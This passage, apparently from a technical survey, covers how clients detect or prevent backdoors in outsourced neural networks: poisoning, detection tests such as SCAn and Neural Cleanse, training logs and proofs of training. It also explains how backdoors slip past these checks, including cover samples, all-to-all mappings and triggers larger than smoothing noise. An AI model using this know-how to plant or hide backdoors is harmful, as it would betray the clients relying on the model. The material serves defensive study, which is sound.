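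With two classes, this is an all-to-all backdoor, since each label turns into the other. The paper's informal description is broader and lets the attacker choose any input and any output. With K classes, that would allow all K(K − 1) pairs at once. No fixed pairing of classes describes this, because the attacker could pick a different target each time for the same source class. An attacker could also limit the signature routine to stop signs without making the backdoor easier for the client to trigger. Undetectability therefore doesn't depend on the mapping from source to target classes.

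The theorem does not show that an ordinary road-sign network can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) came closer, with a backdoor for deep networks that no one can reliably detect from the model alone, even with unlimited computing power. The networks still need a random first layer that training does not change, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also lets the attacker find very different inputs that get almost the same output. The paper also reports that, in the 2022 lattice construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no special power.

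All these constructions need control over the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves with a short argument that an attacker who only poisons data can't match them. If the attacker's labelled examples are enough to teach a network which inputs carry the trigger, anyone else with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple secret rule became easier to plant and to reconstruct at the same time, while success at both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard rule.

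The client can't use this as a test without having triggered inputs and knowing that they are triggered. But it makes the theorem more a warning about whoever controls the training run than about data suppliers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client might be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two answers. The u cancels out. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes errors rare.

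The same idea can protect a model. To handle a suspicious input, the client queries the model on random inputs that look like normal data, where the model is mostly accurate, and works out the answer from those results instead of relying on the model's direct answer alone.

This only works if the true labels follow a rule simple enough to connect one input with others. The 2024 proofs cover labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and yes-or-no labels that depend on a few features or that a shallow decision tree can compute. Labels of photographs probably don't follow such a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call the results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

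Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, seems to do something similar. The 2022 paper shows that it neutralises backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that the attacker can also corrupt the model's answers on everything near a chosen input, so that averaging them returns the wrong label.

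Retraining isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can modify any network so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under further gradient descent, the usual training method. The modification adds a layer, so a client who checks the architecture would notice it.

### Inspecting the training data

When the attacker is a data supplier, the client has the poisoned examples and can look for them. In the usual tests, the client trains a model on the suspect data and checks whether the model's representations of the examples in any class form two groups.

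Activation clustering looks for the two groups as follows:

1. Run every training image through the model and record the output of the last hidden layer.
2. Take one label at a time and compress each of its representations to ten numbers.
3. Split them into two groups by placing two centres, assigning each image to the nearer one, and moving the centres until nothing changes.
4. Measure how well separated the groups are. This step is necessary because the method splits every class in two, including clean ones.

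Spectral signatures, a related test, finds the direction in which the class's representations vary most around their average. It then removes the images that lie farthest from the average in that direction, without splitting the class.

Both tests need the poisoned group to be far from the genuine one. Suppose that a share ε of the images in a class is poisoned, that the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart, and that each group on its own has variance σ² in every direction. Along the line between the two averages, the variance of the whole class is

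σ² + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

With σ² = 1 and 10% poisoned images, a distance of 6 raises the variance from 1 to 4.24, which is easy to notice. A distance of 1 raises it only to 1.09, which ordinary differences in lighting or angle could easily hide.

An ordinary all-to-one backdoor produces a large distance between the groups because the trigger dominates the representation, while cover samples reduce that distance. Tang and colleagues measured the effect on activation clustering with 1,376 road-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of backdoor. The table gives the share of clean classes that each test wrongly flags when it is sensitive enough to catch 95% of the target classes.

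| Test | Road signs, source-agnostic | Road signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, source-agnostic | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

On road signs, activation clustering wrongly flags 77.5% of the clean classes, or about 33 of 42, which makes it useless. Tang and colleagues say that the spectral signatures method fails in the same way, but give no figures.

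SCAn, their own test, treats a representation r as the sum of two parts,

r = μ + e

where μ is the same for every image of a class and e is the variation from lighting, angle and so on. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small clean dataset. It then fits each class in two ways, with a single centre and with two centres, and calculates how much better two centres fit. It measures distances relative to normal variation, so a small gap counts for a lot in a direction where images of the same sign hardly ever differ. Activation clustering has no such yardstick.

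Two centres always fit at least slightly better than one, so SCAn compares the improvement for each class with the median over all classes. It divides the difference by a robust estimate of the spread to get an anomaly index, and flags any class whose index is above e² (about 7.4). Clean data amounting to 0.3% of the dataset was enough in one experiment, and the test still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned.

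Comparing classes with the median fails if most classes are targets. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so none stands out. Tang and colleagues found that SCAn began to miss targets once an attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half of the classes were targets.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this case. Its method, AGPD, calculates for each image the direction in which a small change to the network's internal activations would most increase the score of the image's label. In a clean class, these directions are similar for all images. In a target class they spread out, because the network reaches the label differently for a real speed-limit sign than for a stop sign with a sticker. AGPD flags classes with a wide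 spread, then removes the images whose directions differ most from that of a known clean image.

The next table shows the share of poisoned images that each test found on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data.

| Test | All-to-one, small patch | Source-specific, with covers | All-to-all, small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 28.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 16.8% | 29.8% | 0% |
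| SCAn | 96.0% | 100% | 0% |
| AGPD | 90.1% | 100% | 97.3% |

AGPD wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of clean images in all three cases. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it found around 90% of the poisoned images in most attacks, while activation clustering and SCAn found almost none. For all-to-all attacks, it can't compare target classes with clean ones, so it uses a fixed threshold for the spread instead. That threshold worked on these networks, but a client with a different dataset might have to choose a new one.

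Activation clustering's result of zero on an ordinary all-to-one attack seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, who found that it worked perfectly there. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the high poisoning rate is the reason. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and poisoning 10% of the dataset adds another 5,000 images to the target class. About half of that class is then poisoned, which would defeat a test that expects the poisoned group to be small. In the all-to-all attack, the 5,000 poisoned images are spread over ten classes, and activation clustering does a little better. Failing to find two groups therefore doesn't show that a dataset is clean, even if the client is only worried about all-to-one attacks.

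If the trainer secretly added poisoned examples to the client's clean data, the client has no poisoned dataset to inspect. The client can't rely on asking for the data used in training, because the trainer can send back the clean copy. The client needs evidence that a particular dataset produced the weights it received.

### Re-running part of the training

The most direct check is to repeat the training with the same data, code and random numbers and compare the weights. This takes as much computation as the original job, and the client outsourced the job to avoid doing that computation.

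Proof-of-learning lets the client check the training without repeating all of it. The trainer keeps a log with saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a record of which examples it used between them. The client picks a few stretches of the log, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the next checkpoint. The trainer must hand over the log before it learns which stretches the client will repeat.

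Suppose that the client repeats each step with probability p, and that the trainer used undeclared data in k steps. The chance that the client misses all of them is

(1 − p)^k

If the client repeats a random 1% of the training steps, it has a 99% chance of missing a single false step but only a 0.7% chance of missing all of 500 false steps. Random replay is therefore much better at catching poison used throughout the run than at catching one change made by hand.

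Honest repeats of the training also don't match exactly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The client therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest trainer can hide small changes among them. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another replay method, notes that this problem gets worse as the replayed stretches get longer. *PoLO* (2025) lists other attacks on replay, including made-up checkpoints between real ones, forged data records and cheating in steps the client doesn't check. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, object that the original method also misses small changes to the weights, which may be all a backdoor needs.

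Seddik and colleagues have the auditor check every step during training. To save time, the auditor repeats only the update to the last layers of the network, which they found especially sensitive to backdoor training, and leaves the earlier layers fixed. The result must differ from the trainer's weights by less than a threshold based on honest runs. In tests on language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, a check took about a third as long as a training step and reliably caught attacks that had poisoned 10% or more of a batch (the examples used in one step). That is practical for an auditor with its own hardware, but still a lot of work for a client with very little computing power.

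A signed log is the recent method that burdens the client least. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer's software records every step in a chain of signed entries, so nobody can change one entry without breaking the chain. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The software also replays a random 1% of the steps during the run. On language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, training with this method took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Liu and Sharma also adjusted the weights of an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters to match the recorded fingerprint, and the check still caught every altered model.

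However, the software that signs the entries runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma hide its workings and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. This engineering assumption is much less reliable than the cryptographic ones behind the signatures. Their guarantee also gets stronger with the number of false steps, as in the formula above, so it is weakest when only one step is false.

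### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the trainer's software. It shows the client that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a proof of training, the trainer first commits to a dataset and a model by publishing short codes that it can't later match to a different dataset or model. It then proves that running the agreed training procedure on that dataset produces that model. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training, which is its main benefit to a client who receives the weights anyway and so has little use for the secrecy.

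Producing the proof is the expensive part. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proofs of training are much harder than proofs of a single model output because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. The costs vary enormously with what the trainer proves:

| System | What the trainer proves | Cost of producing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training of VGG-11, an image network with 11 layers | About 15 minutes per training step |
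| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Training of a small set of extra weights in a language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | The score of a finished language model on chosen texts | 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 131 seconds for 13 billion |

The Kaizen figure comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving 10,000 training steps would take 104 days, so a client ordering even a modest image classifier can't realistically demand such a proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is more practical because most of the model stays fixed. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours, and a laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

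*zkLLMPoT* proves how well a model does on test texts, not how it was trained, even though its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the texts, and the trainer proves how well those weights do on them. This is useful when the weights are secret, because the trainer can't swap in another model or prepare for the texts. A client who has the weights can run the test itself, and a backdoored model passes it as long as the texts don't contain the trigger. The reported timings cover only the main operations of the network.

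Trusted hardware replaces mathematical proof with a special processor that runs the training in isolation and signs a statement of which code and data it loaded and which weights came out. The processor does the ordinary computation, so nobody has to prove every multiplication. But the client has to trust the manufacturer and assume that a trainer with physical access to the machine can't break into it. *OVIG* treats this as a separate compromise between overhead and trust, alongside replay and cryptographic proofs.

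### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof of training shows that this procedure, run on this committed data, produced these weights, but not that the data is clean. If a supplier has put stop signs with stickers into the dataset, an honest trainer will produce a backdoored model and a valid proof. Seddik and colleagues make the same point about their own check, which an attacker passes by truthfully declaring the data it used.

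A client who supplied the data can close this gap by comparing the commitment with its own copy. If the two match, the trainer added nothing. If the trainer supplied the data, the client also has to inspect it, which may be possible even when the data must stay private. The survey describes ZkAudit, which lets a trainer commit to its data and weights and later prove its answers to an auditor's questions about them. But the audit helps only if its questions can detect the attack, and an all-to-all attack would pass an audit based on SCAn.

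The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. In the lattice construction, the trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor through the initial weights. The client can't detect it by inspecting these weights because they look random. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. For most clients, the easiest option is to send a random seed with the order.

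All of this assumes the client knows what training procedure it wants. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise. A client who can't judge the trainer's procedure gains little from proof that the trainer followed it.

### Which demand helps against which attacker

| Demand | Trainer working on the client's data | Supplier of data | Supplier of a pre-trained model | Does the source-target mapping matter? |
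|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set, for inspection | No, the trainer can return the clean copy | Yes | Only with proof that this set produced the weights | Yes, a good test for one kind can miss another |
| A log with random replay | Yes, if enough steps were false | No, the poison is in the declared data | Only if the supplier logged its own run and the client inspects the data | Only through the number of false steps |
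| A proof of the whole run, with the client's data and seed | Yes | No | Only for the supplier's own run, with inspected data and trustworthy random numbers | No |
| The same run on trusted hardware | Yes, if the hardware is secure | No | As for a proof | No |

When training is fully outsourced, the best practical choice at present is for the client to supply the data, code and seed, require a training log, and replay randomly chosen parts of it. These checks compare what the trainer did with what it declared, so they work the same way whether the undeclared images all come from one class or from every class.

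The number of false steps still matters, and a very narrow backdoor may need only a few. Chen and colleagues used five poisoned images to plant a backdoor triggered by a single photograph. If each image appears once per pass through the data and the trainer makes ten passes, at most 50 steps are false. A client who replays 1% of the steps would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. Replaying 10% would cut that chance to about 0.5%.

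## Testing accuracy before accepting the model

A client who has no proof of training can still test the finished model. The usual test compares the model's accuracy on held-out examples with the threshold a*. This works well against a careless trainer but badly against a backdoor, because none of those examples carries the trigger. The client can sometimes learn a little more by checking accuracy on each class separately.

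### Handwritten digits

The founding evidence comes from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues. They started with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly after honest training. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They planted the backdoors by poisoning the training data, and for some attacks they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size.

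| Network | Error on clean digits | Error on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50% | – |
| One-to-one, all 90 pairs of digits | 0.45% to 0.67% | At most 0.09% |
| All-to-all | 0.48% | 0.56% |

The least successful one-to-one attack, which made the network classify a 1 as a 5, failed on only about one in 1,100 triggered images.

The client can measure only the error on clean digits. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the honest network gets 50 wrong and the worst of the 90 backdoored networks gets 67 wrong. The standard error of the difference between these counts is about 11, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, especially as the largest of 90. In the 2019 version of the paper, Gu and colleagues conclude that validation testing can't detect the attack, which is clearly right for the digits.

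Checking accuracy on each digit separately doesn't help detect the backdoor either. In the all-to-all attack, no digit's clean error changed by more than 0.2 percentage points, or about two images. The one-to-one results aren't broken down by digit, but even if 17 extra errors all fell on the same digit, they would raise its error by only about 1.7 points.

### Road signs

The second experiment was closer to real use. The network had to find road signs in photographs taken from a car and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues trained three one-to-one backdoors, each meant to make the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. The stickers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The first four rows of the table give the accuracy on signs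 without a sticker.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| All signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The backdoored network labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. This shows that the attack can work outside the dataset, but one photograph is not enough to tell how often it does.

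In the random-target attack, where any wrong label counts as success, the network backdoored with the yellow square sticker correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs but only 1.3% of signs with the sticker.

The one-to-one road-sign attacks with the yellow square and the flower lowered clean accuracy by less than 1%. The bomb lowered it by 2.9 points, although the paper's introduction puts the loss from the road-sign backdoors at less than 1%. A client who had set a* at 85% would still have accepted all of these networks.

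### Accuracy class by class

The bomb network's accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 12 points, while its accuracy on the other two classes barely changed. Whether a client would notice the drop depends on how many speed-limit signs it held out for testing.

Suppose the client tests the returned network on 200 speed-limit signs and an honest network on another 200. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and each test has n images, the standard error of the difference is

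√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

For a drop in accuracy from 88.3% to 76.3%, the standard error is 3.8 points, so the drop is 3.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a drop that large in less than one in a thousand tests. With 50 images in each test, the standard error doubles to 7.5 points, and the same drop is 1.6 standard errors. Chance produces that about once in 18 tests, so a client testing 43 classes should expect about two false alarms from a network without a backdoor.

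Testing both networks on the same images usually makes the comparison sharper. Then only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If b images defeat only the returned network and c images defeat only the honest one, the drop is

(b − c) / √(b + c)

standard errors. For example, b = 28 and c = 4 out of 200 images is also a drop of 12 points, but it is now 4.2 standard errors.

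An honestly trained network is hard to get for comparison, since a client who could train one wouldn't need the trainer. The client could order the same job from a second, unrelated trainer, or train a smaller network itself and check whether it and the delivered network are least accurate on the same classes.

Even a clear drop doesn't prove that a backdoor exists or identify its target. In the random-target attack, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs also fell, from 88.3% to 83.2%, even though that attack had no single target class. Accuracy on speed-limit signs may be the first to fall in this network when the training data gets messier. The published results cover only one network for each attack and sticker, so they don't show how much two honest networks would differ. A drop is a reason to question the trainer and keep testing.

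There is also a theoretical reason to look at classes separately. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a very simple classifier with two equally common classes. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share π of the source class and gives those examples the target label. Average clean accuracy then changes only in proportion to π², because the classifier's margins for the two clean classes shift by opposite amounts. Roughly speaking, if both classes start with an accuracy of Φ(S), where Φ is the normal distribution function, they end up at

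Φ(S − δ) and Φ(S + δ)

for some small δ. If both start at 95%, a shift of δ = 0.1 moves one to 93.9% and the other to 96.0%, but the average only to 94.9%.

In this simple model the source class loses accuracy, because the mislabelled examples push the classifier towards the target label. The bomb network lost accuracy on its target class instead. A client therefore has to check every class for a drop and can't assume the worst one is the target.

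### Evidence since 2017

Later results were mostly similar to the first ones. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and 60 honest ones for *SoK* (a 2023 study of triggers, not the 2025 review with the same short title). Average clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for almost every combination of dataset and network. The largest fall was from 83.96% to 81.90%, at a poisoning rate of 2%. Some of these backdoors hardly worked, though, so the averages are weaker evidence about successful attacks than the number of models suggests.

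A one-to-one backdoor doesn't have to lower accuracy measurably, even on its source class. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) reports averages over 24 attacks on CIFAR-10, each with a randomly chosen pair of classes. The backdoored models classified 91.77% of clean source-class images correctly, compared with 92.55% for models trained without a backdoor. The standard errors were about one percentage point, so the difference isn't measurable. Yet the backdoored models gave the attacker's label to 82% of source-class images with the trigger.

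*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering ten attacks on four sets of photographs. The table gives clean accuracy for three of the attacks, all of which succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 94.7% | 73.3% | 59.2% | 87.7% |
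| Small patch, 5% poisoned | 94.5% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 88.3% |
| Slightly warped images, 5% poisoned | 93.4% | 66.8% | 57.9% | 86.6% |
| Backdoor written directly into the weights | 94.3% | 72.0% | 56.0% | 87.6% |

Most of the other results were also within about a point of the honest network, and on Imagenette several backdoored networks were more accurate. The exceptions are large enough to notice. Warping lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, and by 8.6 points on Imagenette in a version with less poison. But a trainer can measure clean accuracy before returning the model, and can try another attack if the drop is too big.

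Testing clean accuracy alone can also miss an all-to-all backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) hid a trigger in the way image compression distributes fine detail over a picture. On the German road signs, their all-to-all network had a clean accuracy of 99.17%, against 99.22% for a network without a backdoor, and it gave 99.46% of triggered images the label the attacker intended.

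Clean images may contain other clues to a backdoor, however. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a test for networks that find objects in a picture, like the one in the road-sign experiment. Such a network produces many overlapping boxes, each with a class, and then discards most of them. The test counts how often each class appears among these raw predictions on clean images and compares the counts with statistics from the training data. A large mismatch suggests a backdoor. Accuracy can miss the mismatch because it depends only on the boxes the network keeps. A client can read the raw predictions with the model's weights, but usually not through an online interface alone.

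### Guessing the trigger

A more direct test is to put stickers on some of the held-out images and see whether the labels change, but the tester must guess a sticker close enough to the real trigger. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained a backdoor on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, using a black and grey square of three by three pixels as the trigger. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened the attack, but brightening them did not.

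A rough calculation shows what this means for a client who guesses at random. A square of this size fits into 900 positions. Suppose that it works up to two pixels from its original place in every direction, which makes 25 positions. If each of its nine pixels is either black or white, there are 512 possible patterns. If only the right pattern works, the chance of a successful guess is

25 / (900 × 512)

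or one in 18,432. Real networks also react to near misses, which improves the odds. But the attacker can use more colours or a larger pattern, or warp the whole image in a way that no sticker resembles.

Guessing works much better if the client knows what sort of trigger to expect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, tested models from TrojAI, a public collection for research on backdoor detection. Half of the models had a backdoor, triggered by either a single-colour polygon or one of five known photo filters. Some backdoors worked on every class and others on only one or two.

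Zhang and colleagues looked for the polygons by pasting plain squares of a random colour onto clean images of each class, in four positions and nine sizes, and counting high-confidence changes in the predicted label. Testing one random colour exposed 54% of the poisoned models. If each new colour had an independent 54% chance of exposing a poisoned model, four colours would expose 96%. In practice, each extra colour also added false alarms, and the method's overall accuracy was highest with four.

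The position of the square made no difference in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to convolutional layers, which can detect the same pattern anywhere in an image, but the networks that Li, Zhai and colleagues tested had such layers too. A more likely explanation is that the TrojAI triggers were at random positions on the signs, while the square on CIFAR-10 was always in the same place.

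A physical sticker on a road sign has to work as a trigger at different distances and angles, so the attacker has to train the network to accept some variation. This makes the trigger a little easier for the client to guess. The client should start by testing objects that someone could plausibly attach to a sign, such as sticky notes in common colours.

Stickers can also make an honest network less accurate. In the random-target experiment, the yellow square lowered the honest road-sign network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% overall, and from 88.3% to 72.6% on speed-limit signs. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for such effects in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* and found much stronger ones. In one honestly trained network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 94% of 50,000 test photographs to be classified the same way. They found 315 such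 weaknesses in 56 downloaded models. A random sticker is unlikely to hit one, but if it does, the client has found a real vulnerability but no proof that the trainer put it there.

### The table to fill in

A client that looks only at the overall success rate can miss a one-to-one backdoor, even if it has guessed the exact trigger. With 43 equally common road signs, a perfect backdoor of this kind changes the predictions for only 2.4% of the images outside the target class, and a sticker can easily cause more errors than that in a model with no backdoor. The client should therefore make a separate table of true class against predicted label for each trigger it tries.

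With 20 images of each class, the table for a one-to-one backdoor from stop to speed limit might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| True class | Correct without the sticker | With the sticker: "stop" | With the sticker: "speed limit" | With the sticker: "warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 18 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 17 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
| Warning | 18 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

The client should also record the wrong labels without the sticker, because some classes, such as dogs and cats, are easy to confuse anyway. If a comparison network is available, the client can correct each cell for both ordinary confusion and the distraction of the sticker:

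excess(s, t) = (R′ − R) − (H′ − H)

R is the share of images of class s that the returned network labels t when they don't have the sticker, and R′ is the share when they do. H and H′ are the corresponding shares for the honest network.

The same correction works for accuracy. In the random-target experiment, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy on speed-limit signs by 82.4 points and the honest network's by 15.7. The difference of 66.7 points is too large to be explained by the sticker's distraction alone.

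This test needs far fewer images than the comparison of clean accuracies, because a working trigger changes most labels in a cell. Ten images per class are often enough. For example, if a model normally mistook 6% of dogs for cats, it would mistake at least five out of ten dogs for cats in only about one in 6,600 samples. Trying many triggers on a few images therefore makes sense. For a model with ten classes, testing 1,000 triggers on ten images per class takes 100,000 classifications, which even a client with little computing power can run.

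| What the model contains | Accuracy on clean images | Table for the right trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one backdoor | Usually normal, sometimes lower in one class | One high cell, often with smaller increases in the same column |
| All-to-one backdoor | Usually normal, sometimes lower in one class | High values all the way down one column |
| All-to-all backdoor | Usually normal | One high wrong cell in each row, each in a different column |
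| Random-target backdoor | Normal or slightly lower | Few correct labels, with the wrong ones scattered |
| Backdoor for one particular photograph | Normal | No effect, unless the client happens to test that photograph |
| No backdoor, but a distracting sticker | Normal | Similar losses in the comparison network |

If no cell stands out, the client has ruled out only the triggers that it tried, on the classes that it tried them on.

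A column with several raised cells can be hard to interpret, because collateral damage from a one-to-one backdoor looks much like a backdoor with several intended source classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) notes this difficulty and attributes the damage to other classes' resemblance to the source class. The client can reject the model without knowing which it is, but should test the trigger on every class before deciding that only one is affected.

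## Searching for a trigger that works on every class

A client who has the model's weights can start from clean images and compute the smallest sticker that makes the model classify all of them as, for example, speed-limit signs. Researchers call this trigger inversion. If a few pixels are enough for one class while every other class needs a large patch, the client has good reason to suspect a backdoor. The method works well on many all-to-one backdoors but can miss narrow ones almost completely.

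### The search

The best-known version is *Neural Cleanse*. For each possible target class t, the client looks for a mask m and a picture u that minimise

ℓ(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u), t) + λ|m|

averaged over its clean images x. The expression inside f puts the sticker on the image, and f gives the network's scores for the result. The loss ℓ is large when the network considers t unlikely. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a solid sticker of four by four pixels has size 16. The weight λ sets how much a larger sticker costs.

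The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so stickers can be semi-transparent and the client can use gradient descent, changing every value in m and u a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the total. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t. The client repeats the search for each of the K classes and compares the mask sizes.

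In a model with an all-to-one backdoor, the attacker's trigger sends nearly every image to the target class t, so the smallest mask that does this should be no larger than the trigger. A pattern that sends images to any other class has to outweigh the evidence for the correct label without help from a backdoor, which usually takes more pixels.

The search doesn't always return the attacker's trigger. In a digit model whose trigger was a 16-pixel square, the recovered mask had size 12.0, and in a road-sign model, 14.7. In two face-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored by a different method, the masks were less than a sixth the size of the real triggers and in a different part of the picture. The recovered triggers still worked, because a network learns only roughly what its trigger looks like and the search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor.

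### How small is suspicious

Mask sizes depend on the images and the network, so *Neural Cleanse* has no fixed size limit. It compares each mask with the median instead:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. For a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. One tiny mask would distort the standard deviation but hardly affect the MAD. The client flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

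In an invented example, a model has ten classes, and nine of its masks have sizes 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The tenth mask belongs to the attacker's target.

| | All-to-one backdoor | Narrow backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the tenth mask | 30 | 85 |
| Median of all ten | 99 | 99 |
| Distance from the median | 69 | 14 |
| MAD | 5 | 5 |
| Anomaly index | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Result | Flagged | Passes |

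The narrow backdoor goes undetected even though its target has the smallest mask. That mask would have to be about 84 or smaller for the backdoor to be flagged.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six models with all-to-one backdoors and clean versions of the same models. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one was below 2. In the backdoored models, the search also flagged some classes that the backdoors didn't target, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in the face-recognition model. The researchers don't consider this a problem because those classes are easier to attack, but it is more of a problem for a client who wants to know whether the trainer cheated.

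False alarms can also occur in models without a backdoor. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would have masks small enough to flag, and about one in five clean models with ten classes would have at least one such class. The real rate can be higher. In tests reported in *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), *Neural Cleanse* flagged 13 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models.

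The search also takes a lot of computing. On one graphics processor, it took 14.6 seconds per class for the face-recognition model, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours and still found the target. For larger models, the full search could take up to 17 days.

### The same search on a one-to-one backdoor

Tang and colleagues ran the original *Neural Cleanse* code on 1,376 road-sign models, 32 for each of the 43 possible target classes. Each model had a backdoor for one source class, and they had used cover samples to limit the backdoor to that class.

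| | Target classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 3,096 |
| Not flagged | 1,287 | 54,696 |
| Share flagged | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The test found 6.5% of the targets, and only 2.8% of its flags were correct. A class picked at random would be correct 2.3% of the time, so the client could learn almost nothing from a flag.

This happens because the search looks for one sticker that works on images from every other class. Suppose the attacker's sticker turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs. The search then has to find another pattern for the other 41 source classes. A pattern strong enough for all of those will usually work on stop signs too, so the backdoor hardly reduces the number of pixels the search needs to change.

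The standard all-to-all backdoor escapes detection for the same reason, since its trigger sends only one class to each target. Even if the masks were small, the median would not help detect it, just as with SCAn.

Some one-to-one backdoors are much easier to find. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also planted single-source backdoors in CIFAR-10 models by ordinary poisoning, without cover samples. *Neural Cleanse* identified the right target in 93.3% of the models whose trigger was a small patch from *BadNets*, and in 90% of those whose trigger was a single-colour patch. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' findings, because without cover samples a patch trigger often works on many images from other classes too, so the search can find a small pattern.

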